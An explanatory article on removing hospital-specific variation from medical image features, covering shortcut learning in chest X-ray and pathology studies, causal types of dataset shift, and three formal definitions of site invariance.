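# Removing hospital-specific variation from medical image features, and the risk of losing diagnostic signal

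## How a hospital leaves its mark on medical images

The same tumour looks different on slides from two laboratories, and a brain scan changes with the make of the scanner. Diagnostic software trained on one hospital's images often makes more mistakes on another's, so developers try to remove hospital-specific variation from the image features it uses. But hospitals differ in their patients as well as their equipment, so some of the variation between their images reflects disease.

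The *site* of an image is the hospital, laboratory or scanner it comes from. A *site effect*, or batch effect, is any systematic difference between images from different sites, whatever its cause. *Technical variation* is the part of a site effect that comes from how the image was made, and that would change if the same patient were imaged elsewhere. *Harmonisation* is any procedure meant to remove site effects while keeping biological differences.

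### From image to features to diagnosis

A diagnostic network works in two stages. The first stage, the encoder, uses many layers of arithmetic to turn the pixels into a list of numbers, called the *features* or *embedding* of the image. The list usually has hundreds of entries or more, and a single entry rarely has an obvious meaning. Many encoders are now vision transformers, which cut the image into small squares, turn each square into a vector, and repeatedly update every vector using all the others.

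The second stage turns the list of features into a prediction and can be as simple as a linear classifier, which computes *p* = σ(*w*·*z* + *b*). Here *z* is the list of features, *w* holds one weight per feature, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the sum to a probability between 0 and 1. Training on labelled cases sets *w* and *b*. The classifier's only input is *z*, but if *z* reveals the hospital, training can make the predictions depend on it. Once a correction has removed a sign of disease from *z*, no later step can recover it from the features.

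A *foundation model* provides the first stage ready-made. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025), a review of more than 150 studies, describes the usual method: pretrain a large encoder on a big collection of unlabelled images, run a small labelled set through it, and train a small classifier on the resulting embeddings. Without labels, the pretraining task has to come from the images themselves, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture or matching two altered copies of it. In *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) point out that such training captures any difference in the data, including technical ones. Current pathology models still encode the hospital. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute behind the work, a linear classifier can identify it from their features with 88–98% accuracy.

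That last measurement used a *site probe*, a classifier of the kind just described but trained to predict the site instead of the diagnosis. If the probe predicts the site better than chance, the features contain site information, but a diagnostic classifier trained on the same features may not rely on it.

The usual measure of diagnostic performance is the *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The choice of test images matters as much as the score. Developers commonly hold back a random share of their own images for testing, and those come from the same hospitals as the training set. In a stricter *leave-one-hospital-out test*, they train the model on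 all hospitals but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each hospital.

### From the patient to the file

Hospitals differ in the patients they see, known as their *case mix*, and in how they make their images. In pathology, making an image takes many steps, several of them by hand. Technicians begin by fixing the tissue to stop it decaying. They usually use formalin and then embed the tissue in paraffin wax, but they may freeze it instead when a surgeon needs an answer during an operation. A neural network can easily detect which method was used. *Deep Learning-Based Fixation Type Prediction for Quality Assurance in Digital Pathology* (2026) cites an earlier model that distinguished frozen from paraffin-embedded tissue with 98.91% accuracy by taking a vote over thousands of magnified tiles.

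A technician then cuts the block into slices. *Decoding (digital) histopathology* (Dammak, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) gives 2–5 micrometres as the typical thickness, and each laboratory chooses its own value. *Impact of Tissue Thickness on Computational Quantification of Features* (Shah, Polónia and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of thickness on normal thyroid tissue from 16 surgical specimens. Each specimen was cut at eight thicknesses from 0.5 to 10 micrometres, using the same technician, cutting machine, staining batch and scanner. Thicker slices were darker. Cell nuclei also measured larger as thickness rose to 4 micrometres, probably because a thicker slice is more likely to include the widest part of a nucleus. Pathologists count large, dark nuclei among the signs of cancer, so slice thickness affects the same features they use for diagnosis. Evening out nuclear size between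 two laboratories would be appropriate if only their slices differed, but it would remove diagnostic signal if one of them also saw more cancer.

The next step is staining, routinely with haematoxylin and eosin, which colour nuclei blue-purple and most of the rest pink. The balance between the two dyes varies even within one laboratory, so a laboratory's mark on its images isn't constant. *Color standardization and optimization in whole slide imaging* reports an experiment in which Gray and colleagues stained the same tissue repeatedly. The ratio of the dyes differed by 0.47% on average within a day and by 8.32% between days.

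The slide scanner also affects the colour of the image. *Stain Normalization of Histopathological Images Based on Deep Learning* describes a public dataset in which the same slides look pink when scanned on an Aperio machine and purple on a Hamamatsu. Scanners with the same nominal magnification can also differ in how much tissue each pixel covers. In an example from Dammak and colleagues, a pixel covers 0.5 micrometres on one scanner and 0.25 on another. The compression used to shrink these very large files also alters the pixels.

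Changing the scanner can affect image features in a simple way. The PLISM collection contains tissue from 46 organs, prepared under 13 staining conditions and imaged on 7 scanners, which gives 91 versions of the same biological content. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) plots the features of these images and finds that switching scanners mostly shifts the whole cloud of points, with little change to its shape. Differences in tissue thickness or fixation may not have such a simple effect.

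Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) has no slide to prepare, but the scanner does far more to shape the picture. Yang, Shomal-Zadeh and Gholipour (2025), in *Harmonization in Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, list the technical sources:

- **Field strength.** Scanners run from 0.55 to 7 tesla. Tissues relax at different rates in different fields, so the contrast between, say, grey and white matter changes with the magnet.
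- **Sequence.** This is the programme of radio pulses and magnetic gradients that produces the signal. Manufacturers implement it differently, in ways the operator can neither see nor adjust, so two scanners can disagree even at identical settings. In one experiment, running the same open-source sequence on two manufacturers' scanners cut the disagreement in a measure of white-matter structure by 35–50%, depending on the brain region.
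- **Reconstruction.** The raw signal isn't an image until software converts it into one. Vendors combine the signals from the receiving coils by different methods, and apply different filters for noise and sharpness.

Chest X-rays contain more obvious clues to where they were taken. Hospitals use portable machines for patients who are too unstable to travel to the radiology department, so the type of machine also hints at how ill the patient is. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found that the inpatient wards and emergency department of Mount Sinai Hospital in New York used portable machines from different manufacturers, and that the archive stored the emergency images in inverted colours, with air white instead of black. Technicians also place a metal marker in the corner of the image to show left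 and right, and its appearance varies by hospital. Zech and colleagues name image compression as another possible clue but didn't test it separately.

### Shortcut learning and the pneumonia study of 2018

These differences matter mainly because networks can use them. In *shortcut learning*, a network comes to rely during training on something that accompanies the disease in the training images but isn't a sign of it. The study by Zech and colleagues became the standard example. It used a DenseNet-121 pretrained on ordinary photographs, which is an older kind of network than today's foundation models, and its scores date from 2018, but its design is still worth knowing in detail.

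The team collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai and 3,807 from the Indiana University network. Of the Mount Sinai images, 34.2% were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The researchers trained one neural network on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH, then tested it on new images from those two hospitals and on images from Indiana, as in one round of a leave-one-hospital-out test. The AUC was 0.931 on the new images from the training hospitals and 0.815 on those from Indiana.

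The first figure overstates how well the network detects pneumonia. The same network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. It scored higher on the mixture because the hospital itself strongly predicts the diagnosis there. At the stated rates, roughly 73% of all pairs of one diseased and one healthy image in the joint test set match a Mount Sinai pneumonia with a healthy NIH patient. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gets all of these pairs right. About 25% of pairs come from a single hospital and count half, as ties. Hospital identity alone therefore gives an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues calculated the exact figure as 0.861.

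A second network, trained only to recognise the hospital, correctly identified 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. The metal markers helped but weren't necessary. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence. Within Mount Sinai, a network separated emergency from inpatient images with no errors, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%), so training and testing at a single hospital doesn't prevent a network from using where an image was taken to predict pneumonia.

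A model can recognise the hospital without using that information to predict pneumonia. To study the difference, the researchers drew five training cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% in every cohort but varied how the cases were split between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
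|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the training hospitals had equal rates of pneumonia, the network scored almost the same in Indiana as on images from those hospitals. The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network scored there, but its scores in Indiana did not improve. This is good evidence that shortcuts inflate the scores developers see. The evidence that they also make a network worse elsewhere is weaker. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so the intervals around its scores are wide and overlap across the rows. In the original comparison, where the rates had not been adjusted, the jointly trained network also did better in Indiana (0.815) than networks trained on the NIH or Mount Sinai alone (0.725 and 0.756).

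The 34.2% figure is also uncertain, because Mount Sinai's labels came from a program that read the radiologists' reports and counted pneumonia as present even when the radiologist had only raised it as a possibility. The gap between the hospitals is therefore due partly to differences in their patients and partly to differences in what counted as pneumonia.

### What a change of scanner costs

The pneumonia study combines every kind of difference between hospitals. In *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to isolate the scanner's effect. They split each of seven public datasets into two groups by scanner manufacturer, trained a convolutional network on one group and tested it on both, repeating this ten times. The AUC fell in ten of the thirteen comparisons. The average change was −0.097 for MRI, −0.067 for X-ray and −0.02 for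 computed tomography (CT), where the settings are more standardised.

Those averages may be unreliable. The largest drop was in a network for finding prostate tumours on MRI, which scored 0.791 on Siemens scanners but 0.505 on others, no better than guessing. Without that comparison, the MRI average shrinks to −0.034, smaller than the X-ray figure, which itself rests on two comparisons from one Brazilian dataset. Guo and colleagues also contradict the prostate result in an appendix, where they write that the Siemens-trained networks were the ones that transferred well. Each manufacturer's scanners had also imaged different patients, so differences between the patients may explain some of the loss.

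Putting the same material through different equipment avoids that last problem. In *EXPOSE*, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) used prostate tissue that their hospital had deliberately prepared and scanned in several ways. They predicted relapse within five years of surgery from a foundation model's features. A linear classifier trained on the standard images had an AUC of 0.682 on new standard images and nearly the same AUC (0.686) on images of the same samples from a second scanner. Changes in preparation had a much larger effect on this task, lowering the AUC to 0.605 on thinner sections, 0.582 on thicker ones and 0.617 on overstained ones.

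Changing scanners can distort a model's predicted probabilities without changing its AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a controlled study of identical slides on different scanners in which the AUC barely changed but the calibration shifted, so the same predicted probability no longer corresponded to the same actual risk. A clinic that treats everyone above a fixed threshold would then treat different people depending on which scanner it used.

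The hospital's mark is worth removing, but the features that identify a hospital may also describe its patients, so removing them may discard diagnostic information. For example, the apparent size of nuclei can depend on both the disease and how thickly the hospital slices tissue, and the use of a portable X-ray machine can reflect both the hospital's equipment and a patient who is too ill to leave bed. For MRI, Yang and colleagues conclude that current methods can make images or features look alike across sites, but that researchers still need to check whether the biological information survives.

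## Which differences between hospitals are technical and which are clinical

A network can distinguish Mount Sinai's chest X-rays from the NIH's almost without error, but its accuracy doesn't explain why the images differ. At least five things vary between hospitals: how staff produce the images, how common a disease is, its stage and subtype, the patient population, and the criteria for recording a diagnosis. Only the first is a technical difference.

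Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, laid these differences out as a chain of causes. In their notation *Y* is the recorded diagnosis, *Z* is the true state of the patient's anatomy, which nobody observes directly, and *X* is the image, an imperfect measurement of *Z*. When the diagnosis comes from something like a biopsy, the disease shapes the anatomy and the anatomy shapes the image, so the data at hospital *D* follow

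*P*<sub>D</sub>(*X*, *Y*, *Z*) = *P*<sub>D</sub>(*Y*) · *P*<sub>D</sub>(*Z* | *Y*) · *P*<sub>D</sub>(*X* | *Z*)

and any of the three factors can change from one hospital to another. The order is different when the label comes from the image itself, as when a radiologist outlines a tumour on a scan. Castro and colleagues' way to tell the two situations apart is to imagine editing the image: the radiologist's outline would change, but the biopsy result wouldn't. Labels read off the image add two more ways for hospitals to differ.

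| What differs | Name | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| How staff make the image | Acquisition shift | *P*(*X* given *Z*) | A 3-tesla scanner at one hospital, 1.5 tesla at another |
| How common the disease is | Prevalence shift | *P*(*Y*) | Pneumonia in 34.2% of images or in 1.2% |
| How the disease shows in the body | Manifestation shift | *P*(*Z* given *Y*) | Mostly late-stage tumours at a referral centre |
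| Who the patients are | Population shift | *P*(*Z*) | Older patients, whose brains differ in size and appearance |
| How someone records the label | Annotation shift | *P*(*Y* given *X*) | Trainees grading at one centre, senior radiologists at another |

If a disease is simply more common at the new hospital, and developers know how common it is there, they can reweight the training cases to match. They usually address acquisition shift with harmonisation. Castro and colleagues see no general remedy for manifestation or annotation shift without strong assumptions about what changed, although relabelling part of the data can help with annotation shift.

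### How the hospital enters the data

In a causal diagram, an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. Harmonisation should remove the arrow from the hospital to the image, which is there because different equipment produces different images of the same anatomy.

Disease usually influences which hospital a patient attends, rather than the hospital influencing the disease. Patients end up at a hospital because of where they live, how ill they are and where their doctor refers them. Researchers then select among these patients when they build a dataset. In an example from Castro and colleagues, dermatologists take a biopsy only when a mole looks suspicious, so a dataset with biopsy-confirmed labels contains few of the plainly harmless ones. Selection can also create an association that doesn't exist in the wider population. If a ward admits only people with pneumonia or heart failure, everyone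 there without heart failure has pneumonia, so a normal-looking heart becomes evidence of pneumonia. This effect, called Berkson's paradox, comes from how patients are selected, so changing the scanner doesn't remove it.

A third arrow runs from the hospital to the recorded label, as with Mount Sinai's looser standard for labelling pneumonia. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical case in which software extracts diagnoses from radiology reports more accurately in English than in Spanish. Patients at Spanish-speaking hospitals then get less accurate labels, and an image classifier can learn to associate the marks of those hospitals' scanners with the labelling errors.

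How much of this a network absorbs depends on how easily it can recognise the group. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, write the prediction for an image *x* as a weighted sum over groups *a*:

*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ<sub>a</sub> *p*(*y* | *x*, *a*) · *p*(*a* | *x*)

If the network can identify the group from the image, one weight is close to 1 and the network can learn a separate rule for each group, including its labelling errors. Otherwise, all groups share one rule. Jones and Glocker tested this on eleven pairings of a medical dataset with age, sex or race. They relabelled a quarter of the diseased patients in one group as healthy, trained disease classifiers on the corrupted labels, and tested them on correct ones. Accuracy didn't fall significantly in any pairing where a classifier recognised the group with an AUC below 0.9. Above that level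 the losses grew, mainly for the mislabelled group. None of the groups were hospitals, but networks recognise hospitals at least as easily as any group in that experiment, so they probably learn each hospital's labelling habits too.

Developers generally can't tell from the data alone which causal relationship produced a difference between groups. Jones and colleagues give pairs of examples that look alike statistically but call for opposite treatment. In brain MRI, older patients have more Alzheimer's disease because age is a real risk factor, and a network that ignores age will do worse. In a skin clinic, one racial group may have more disease among its recorded patients only because its members have trouble getting an appointment. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how patients came to be in each dataset. As a rough guide, Jones and colleagues suggest asking whether the association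 would persist where the model will be used.

### The same-patient test

A difference between hospitals is clinical if it would persist when the same patients were imaged elsewhere, and technical if it would not. *When no answer is better than a wrong answer* (Bridgeford, Powell and colleagues, 2025) gives this idea a formal basis by defining a batch effect as a causal effect. Each person has a potential measurement at every site, although researchers normally see only one, and the batch effect is the change in the measurement caused by changing the site.

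A difference that passes the same-patient test can still be an unsound basis for prediction when a model is deployed elsewhere. The skin-clinic patients would have the same lesions wherever a doctor photographed them, so the high rate of disease in their group is clinical, but the rate may not be as high at the next clinic.

When a referral centre sees more advanced tumours, the difference is clinical, because a large, invasive tumour would still be large and invasive on another hospital's scanner. Removing that difference would erase information that a diagnostic model needs. The comparison has to be between scans of the same body on the same day, because the disease may look different at another time. Jones and colleagues describe an ultrasound example in which hospitals in one area refer patients later than in another. A patient from the first area would have been scanned earlier, with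 milder disease, if they had lived in the second. Because the same diagnosis looks different in the two areas, a network may also use scanner artefacts to infer how the disease is likely to look, and fixing the day of the scan doesn't prevent this. Jones and colleagues doubt that this problem can be solved in general without better data.

A portable X-ray can reflect both technical and clinical differences. The manufacturer's colour scheme and text markers are technical, because another hospital's portable machine would leave different ones. The patient's illness is clinical. The use of a portable machine is harder to classify, because the illness led to it and another hospital would probably have made the same choice. Whether this difference persists depends on whether we imagine swapping the machine or the hospital, and the test doesn't specify which.

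It isn't obvious that a model should use such information even when it is stable across hospitals. Zech and colleagues point out that a pneumonia network that scores portable images higher might generalise well, since hospitals everywhere use portable machines for sicker people. They note that it might still be of little use to a doctor who already knows that the patient is too ill to move. They also mention that networks for detecting pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, may learn to recognise the chest tube that treats it. Such a network could miss untreated patients arriving in the emergency department.

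Hospital decisions can account for a good deal of a network's apparent skill. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, worked with 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients. From the image alone their networks identified the scanner model (AUC 1.00) and, less well, whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority (0.79). Fracture itself came out at 0.78. Records of the hospital's own procedures, with no image, predicted fracture better than that, at 0.89. The researchers then chose healthy test cases to resemble the fracture cases:

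- matched on age and sex, the AUC was 0.76
- matched on all recorded patient traits, including pain and a recent fall, it was 0.67
- matched on hospital procedures as well, it was 0.52, no better than guessing.

This matching removes some legitimate information, since a priority order reflects a doctor's suspicion after examining the patient. A network's dependence on the matched variables is also not inevitable. A more accurate fracture network, by Gale and colleagues, kept its AUC of 0.99 after the same kind of matching, though there were fewer variables to match on.

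If one hospital's scanner has a higher resolution and shows lesions that others miss, the difference between the images is technical, because the patient would have the same lesions whichever scanner was used. But removing that difference can also remove diagnostic signal. Blurring the sharper images to match the others would make the hospitals look alike but hide the lesions, and processing the lower-resolution images cannot be relied on to restore detail the scanner never recorded. The scanner may also affect the labels. If radiologists diagnose from the images, the hospital with the better scanner will record more disease, and a difference in equipment will look like a difference in prevalence.

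Differences in how fixation alters the look of cell nuclei are also technical, because half of the same specimen would have looked different if another laboratory had prepared it. But as with slice thickness, making nuclei look more alike across hospitals may also remove signs of cancer. When a laboratory freezes tissue during an operation, the preparation method depends on the patient's situation, so removing its effects may also remove clinical information, as with portable X-rays.

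The test does not cover labelling practice, which can differ between hospitals even when the images are identical. The equivalent check is to have the other hospital's readers label the same image.

The same-patient test requires imaging people or tissue at more than one site. Researchers can cut neighbouring sections from one specimen, or scan volunteers on several machines. Because a person can change between visits, Bridgeford and colleagues recommend randomising the order of the scans or recording the patient's state each time. Most archives contain no such repeat images, so researchers compare similar patients instead. Bridgeford and colleagues tried this on 27 collections of functional brain scans covering more than 1,700 people, matching on age, sex and continent. In 242 of the 351 possible pairs of collections, fewer than 30 scans remained after matching, and they declined to say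 whether a batch effect existed in those pairs. The number is this high partly because matching on continent rules out every intercontinental pair. But age, sex and continent were the only characteristics available for all the collections, and matching on more would have left even fewer people.

### Site signatures in the TCGA cancer slides

The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) is a public archive of more than 20,000 tumour slides with clinical and genetic data, and much of digital pathology research has trained models on it. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) used data from more than 3,000 patients with six types of cancer to examine how well the contributing hospitals could be told apart.

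Patients' cancer stage varied between sites in all six cancers, and three-year progression-free survival varied in all but lung and colorectal adenocarcinoma. In breast cancer, hormone receptor status, molecular subtype and every demographic characteristic the researchers checked also varied. The University of Chicago was the only site where most breast cancer patients had African ancestry, and only two sites had a majority of patients whose disease progressed within three years. A network that recognised these hospitals could therefore predict ancestry and outcome to some extent without using any features of the tumour.

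A convolutional network identified which site a slide came from with an average AUC between 0.964, for squamous lung cancer, and 0.998, for clear cell kidney cancer. Howard and colleagues then tried stain normalisation, which adjusts the colours of each image towards a common standard, and conversion to greyscale. The AUC fell modestly but stayed above 0.85 for every cancer with every method. This is partly because these methods work on colour, and the sites also differed in texture, meaning how the brightness of neighbouring pixels is related. In the normalised breast slides, every texture measure still varied more between sites than any colour measure did. Howard and colleagues warn against simply normalising texture as well, because it is closely tied to the biology of the tumour.

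The researchers believe the site signature is mostly technical. A network given only the patients' clinical characteristics identified the site with an average AUC of 0.623, far below the AUC achieved with the images. They also ran a simulation with 69 slides from a single hospital, the University of Pittsburgh. They marked 23 of the slides as a pretend site, varied its share of tumours without oestrogen receptors, and shifted the colours of its slides by up to 5%. Once the colour shift affected enough slides, it outweighed the biological difference. With all 23 shifted, the network identified them perfectly, and even greyscale normalisation lowered the AUC only to 0.934.

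This evidence reasonably supports the claim that technical differences are enough to identify a site, but it doesn't show that the identifying features contain no biological information. The clinical records leave out most of what a tumour looks like, and the simulation compared only one biological trait with one artificial tint.

The more influential part of the study is its testing method. In ordinary cross-validation, researchers divide the patients into groups, or folds, train the network on all folds but one, test it on the remaining fold, and repeat until each fold has been used for testing. Patients from one hospital usually land in several folds, so the network is tested on patients from hospitals that were also in its training data. Howard and colleagues proposed *preserved-site cross-validation*, which keeps all patients from a hospital in the same fold. It works like leave-one-hospital-out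 testing, but leaves out a group of hospitals at a time.

Grouping whole hospitals tends to produce lopsided folds, with most of the positive cases in one of them. The researchers therefore let an optimiser assign the sites. Let *m*<sub>s,c</sub> be 1 if site *s* goes into fold *c* and 0 otherwise, let *n*<sub>s,f</sub> be the number of patients at site *s* in class *f* (say, mutation present), and let *N*<sub>f</sub> be the total number in that class. With *k* folds, the optimiser minimises

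Σ<sub>f,c</sub> ( Σ<sub>s</sub> *m*<sub>s,c</sub> *n*<sub>s,f</sub> − *N*<sub>f</sub>/*k* )²

subject to each site going into exactly one fold. With three folds, this balanced the classes perfectly for 32 of 58 characteristics. Seven remained badly unbalanced, all in colorectal cancer, which had fewer contributing sites.

Keeping the sites apart lowered the AUC by 0.069 on average across the 58 characteristics. Of the 56 that the networks could predict under ordinary cross-validation, 20 were no longer detectable. Some of the larger changes were these:

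| Predicted from the slide | Sites mixed across folds (AUC) | Each site in one fold (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Ancestry, squamous lung cancer | 0.789 | 0.504 |
| Ancestry, colorectal cancer | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| Three-year progression-free survival, squamous lung cancer | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| Three-year progression-free survival, head and neck cancer | 0.614 | 0.548 |
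| *PIK3R1* mutation, squamous lung cancer | 0.614 | 0.386 |

Predictions of tumour grade, lobular versus ductal breast cancer, and oestrogen receptor status, which all have a clear basis in the tissue, lost little or no performance. The ancestry result for breast cancer is the most informative, because ancestry has known links to breast tumour biology, such as higher grade, yet the network apparently inferred it from the hospital. Howard and colleagues checked for this directly in the Chicago slides. Networks trained with the sites mixed were more likely to assign African ancestry wrongly there, as would be expected if they had learned that Chicago's slides usually came from patients of African ancestry. That comparison is suggestive at best, because it rests on 20 patients, only three of them of European ancestry, and its statistics treat 2,206 image tiles as separate observations.

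A lower score when training and test data come from different hospitals doesn't prove that the lost signal was technical. Howard and colleagues acknowledge that differences between the patients could explain some of the decline, and that separating the sites can hide a true biological association if it occurs at only one of them. If a single hospital contributes nearly all the cases of a rare subtype, a network tested on that hospital was trained on almost no examples of the subtype. Some of the mutations were also rare enough for chance to affect their scores, which may be why the *PIK3R1* score was below 0.5.

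Newer networks have the same problem. *Biased data, biased AI* extended the site measurement to 8,579 TCGA slides from more than 140 institutions. Features from a network pretrained on images of everyday objects identified the institution with 70% accuracy. Features from a network with the same structure, trained to classify cancer types on TCGA, identified it with more than 86% accuracy. Some of that accuracy could reflect clinical differences, since institutions contributed different mixtures of cancers and recognising the cancer helps narrow down the institution.

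Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation*, tested current foundation models on lymph node images from two Dutch hospitals, deliberately linking hospital to disease. In the most extreme version, all the healthy training tissue came from one hospital and all the tumour tissue from the other, and the test images reversed this. The AUC of classifiers built on the models' features fell almost to zero, meaning they ranked nearly every tumour image below nearly every healthy one. Stain normalisation helped but did not restore the original performance.

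In the training set, the tumour images were exactly the images from the second hospital, so a classifier could fit the labels by detecting either the tumour or the hospital. The classifiers learned to detect the hospital, presumably because it was the stronger pattern in the features. The images did contain enough information to detect the tumour, since Zhang and colleagues' own method, which has a language model describe the tissue in words and then turns the description into features, lost no accuracy on the same images.

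### Demographic signal in brain MRI

Networks can also predict a patient's age, sex and race from a brain scan, and patient populations differ between hospitals in all three. If the predictions rely on scanner settings that happen to correlate with these traits, harmonisation could safely remove that information. If they rely on the brain itself, the part of the site effect caused by differences between patients is anatomical. Avci, Achara and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two sources in *Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI*.

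They used pretrained networks to split each scan into an anatomical image, which keeps the shape of the brain but has as little scanner-dependent contrast as possible, and a list of 512 numbers describing the contrast. They then trained separate predictors on the whole scan, the anatomy and the contrast. The scans came from three public collections. OASIS and ADNI have mostly older participants, while those in the Human Connectome Project (HCP) were about 23 to 36 years old. Predictions of sex are scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for women and men, so guessing gives 0.5.

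Within each collection, anatomy predicted sex as well as the whole scan did (0.93–0.96 against 0.92–0.95), while contrast scored 0.71–0.81, clearly better than guessing. The gap between anatomy and contrast widened when Avci and colleagues trained on one collection and tested on another. Contrast then scored between 0.50 and 0.59 in five of the six combinations and 0.70 in the sixth. Anatomy's scores fell less, and in some cases anatomy beat the whole scan. For example, predictors trained on OASIS and tested on HCP scored 0.82 from anatomy and 0.65 from the whole scan. Predictors trained on HCP gained nothing from separating anatomy from contrast.

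In both HCP and ADNI, predicting age from contrast was hardly better than guessing the average age for everybody. The average error in HCP was 2.77 years, close to the 2.67 years from whole scans, but HCP participants are so close in age that guessing the average would be off by only roughly three years. In ADNI, the error from contrast was 5.61 years.

The separation was also incomplete. A classifier could still identify from the anatomical images which of 15 scanner and protocol groups a scan belonged to with 42.5% accuracy, compared with 6.7% by guessing. Contrast also predicted the volume inside the skull, with an *R*² of 0.805 (1 is perfect). Avci and colleagues found that scanner settings alone, without any image, gave an *R*² of 0.739, and concluded that most of the contrast predictor's accuracy came from different people being scanned with different settings. The contrast predictor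 was a smaller network than the others, which may have reduced its accuracy, and ADNI included only 84 Black participants, so the figures for race are unreliable.

Even so, the transfer results are fairly strong evidence that models recognize sex mainly from anatomy, and the pattern for race is similar. Chest X-rays may be different, since Avci and colleagues cite earlier work in which acquisition settings contributed substantially to the recognition of race. In brain MRI, two hospitals with different patients will remain distinguishable even after a perfect correction for their scanners. A developer who keeps correcting until a probe can no longer identify the hospital will therefore have to remove anatomical information, which doctors use to diagnose diseases such as Alzheimer's, where they look for brain shrinkage.

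## Three meanings of invariance to the hospital

Researchers use at least three definitions of "invariant to the hospital". Features that differ between hospitals only because the patients do count as invariant under some of these definitions but not others. Here *Z* stands for the features, *S* for the site and *Y* for the diagnosis, whereas Castro and colleagues use *Z* for the anatomy.

- *Marginal invariance*: the features have the same overall distribution at every site. *P*(*Z* | *S* = *s*) is the same for all *s*, or equivalently *I*(*Z*; *S*) = 0.
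- *Class-conditional invariance*: among patients with the same diagnosis, the features have the same distribution at every site. *P*(*Z* | *Y* = *y*, *S* = *s*) is the same for all *s*, for each diagnosis *y*, or *I*(*Z*; *S* | *Y*) = 0.
- *Same-patient invariance*: a patient's features would be the same whichever site made the image. If *X*(*s*) is the image that site *s* would produce and *g* is the encoder, then *g*(*X*(*s*)) = *g*(*X*(*s*′)) for every patient and every pair of sites.

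The mutual information *I*(*Z*; *S*) measures how much knowing the features reduces uncertainty about the site, in bits on average. It is zero only when features and site are statistically independent, in which case no site probe can do better than guessing without the features. *I*(*Z*; *S* | *Y*) is the same quantity calculated within each diagnosis and then averaged across diagnoses.

Same-patient invariance has no such formula, because it compares two images of one person and usually only one exists. It adapts a definition that *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gave for predictions.

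### Four small examples

Suppose hospitals A and B have 100 patients each, and the encoder produces a single feature that is either 0 or 1.

| When the feature is 1 | Marginal | Class-conditional | Same-patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| For every patient with cancer and nobody else: 50 at A, 10 at B | No | Yes | Yes |
| For the 50 cancers at A. At B, for the 10 cancers and for 40 healthy patients whose tissue B sliced too thickly | Yes | No | No |
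| For advanced cancer only. Each hospital has 50 cancers, of which 40 are advanced at A and 10 at B | No | No | Yes |
| At A, for patients with some harmless trait; at B, for patients without it. Half the patients in each diagnosis have the trait at both hospitals | Yes | Yes | No |

For any two definitions, some row satisfies one and violates the other, so none of them implies another. The example with the harmless trait is a medical version of one in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023). In this example, a site probe detects no hospital information in the feature, even among patients with the same diagnosis, yet every patient's feature would flip at the other hospital. Fawkes and Evans also prove more generally that no kind of statistical independence puts a lower limit on the chance that a patient's value would stay the same.

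The definitions do become linked under extra assumptions. For a disease that is either present or absent, with prevalence π<sub>s</sub> at site *s*, class-conditional invariance gives

*P*(*z* | *s*) = π<sub>s</sub> *P*(*z* | *Y* = 1) + (1 − π<sub>s</sub>) *P*(*z* | *Y* = 0)

If prevalence is the same at every hospital, so is the right-hand side, and marginal invariance follows. If prevalence differs, marginal invariance can also hold only if the two distributions on the right are identical, which means the features carry no information about the disease.

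Same-patient invariance leads to the others only when the hospitals have comparable patients. Veitch and colleagues prove that same-patient invariance implies class-conditional invariance when the disease shapes the image, as with a biopsy label. But their causal diagram allows the site to be associated only with the diagnosis, not with anything else about the patient, such as how advanced the disease is. Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2020), in *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching*, allow the site to be associated with these other characteristics too, and show that the ideal features then violate both marginal and class-conditional invariance. Their assumption is more realistic for hospitals. In the TCGA slides, cancer stage varied between sites in all six cancers that Howard and colleagues examined.

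### What data each one needs

Checking marginal invariance requires only the images and the site each came from. Checking class-conditional invariance also requires diagnoses, with enough patients for each diagnosis at each site. Each diagnosis must also mean the same thing at every site. If one hospital records possible pneumonia as pneumonia, its pneumonia group will contain healthier people than the other hospitals' groups, and matching the groups would be a mistake.

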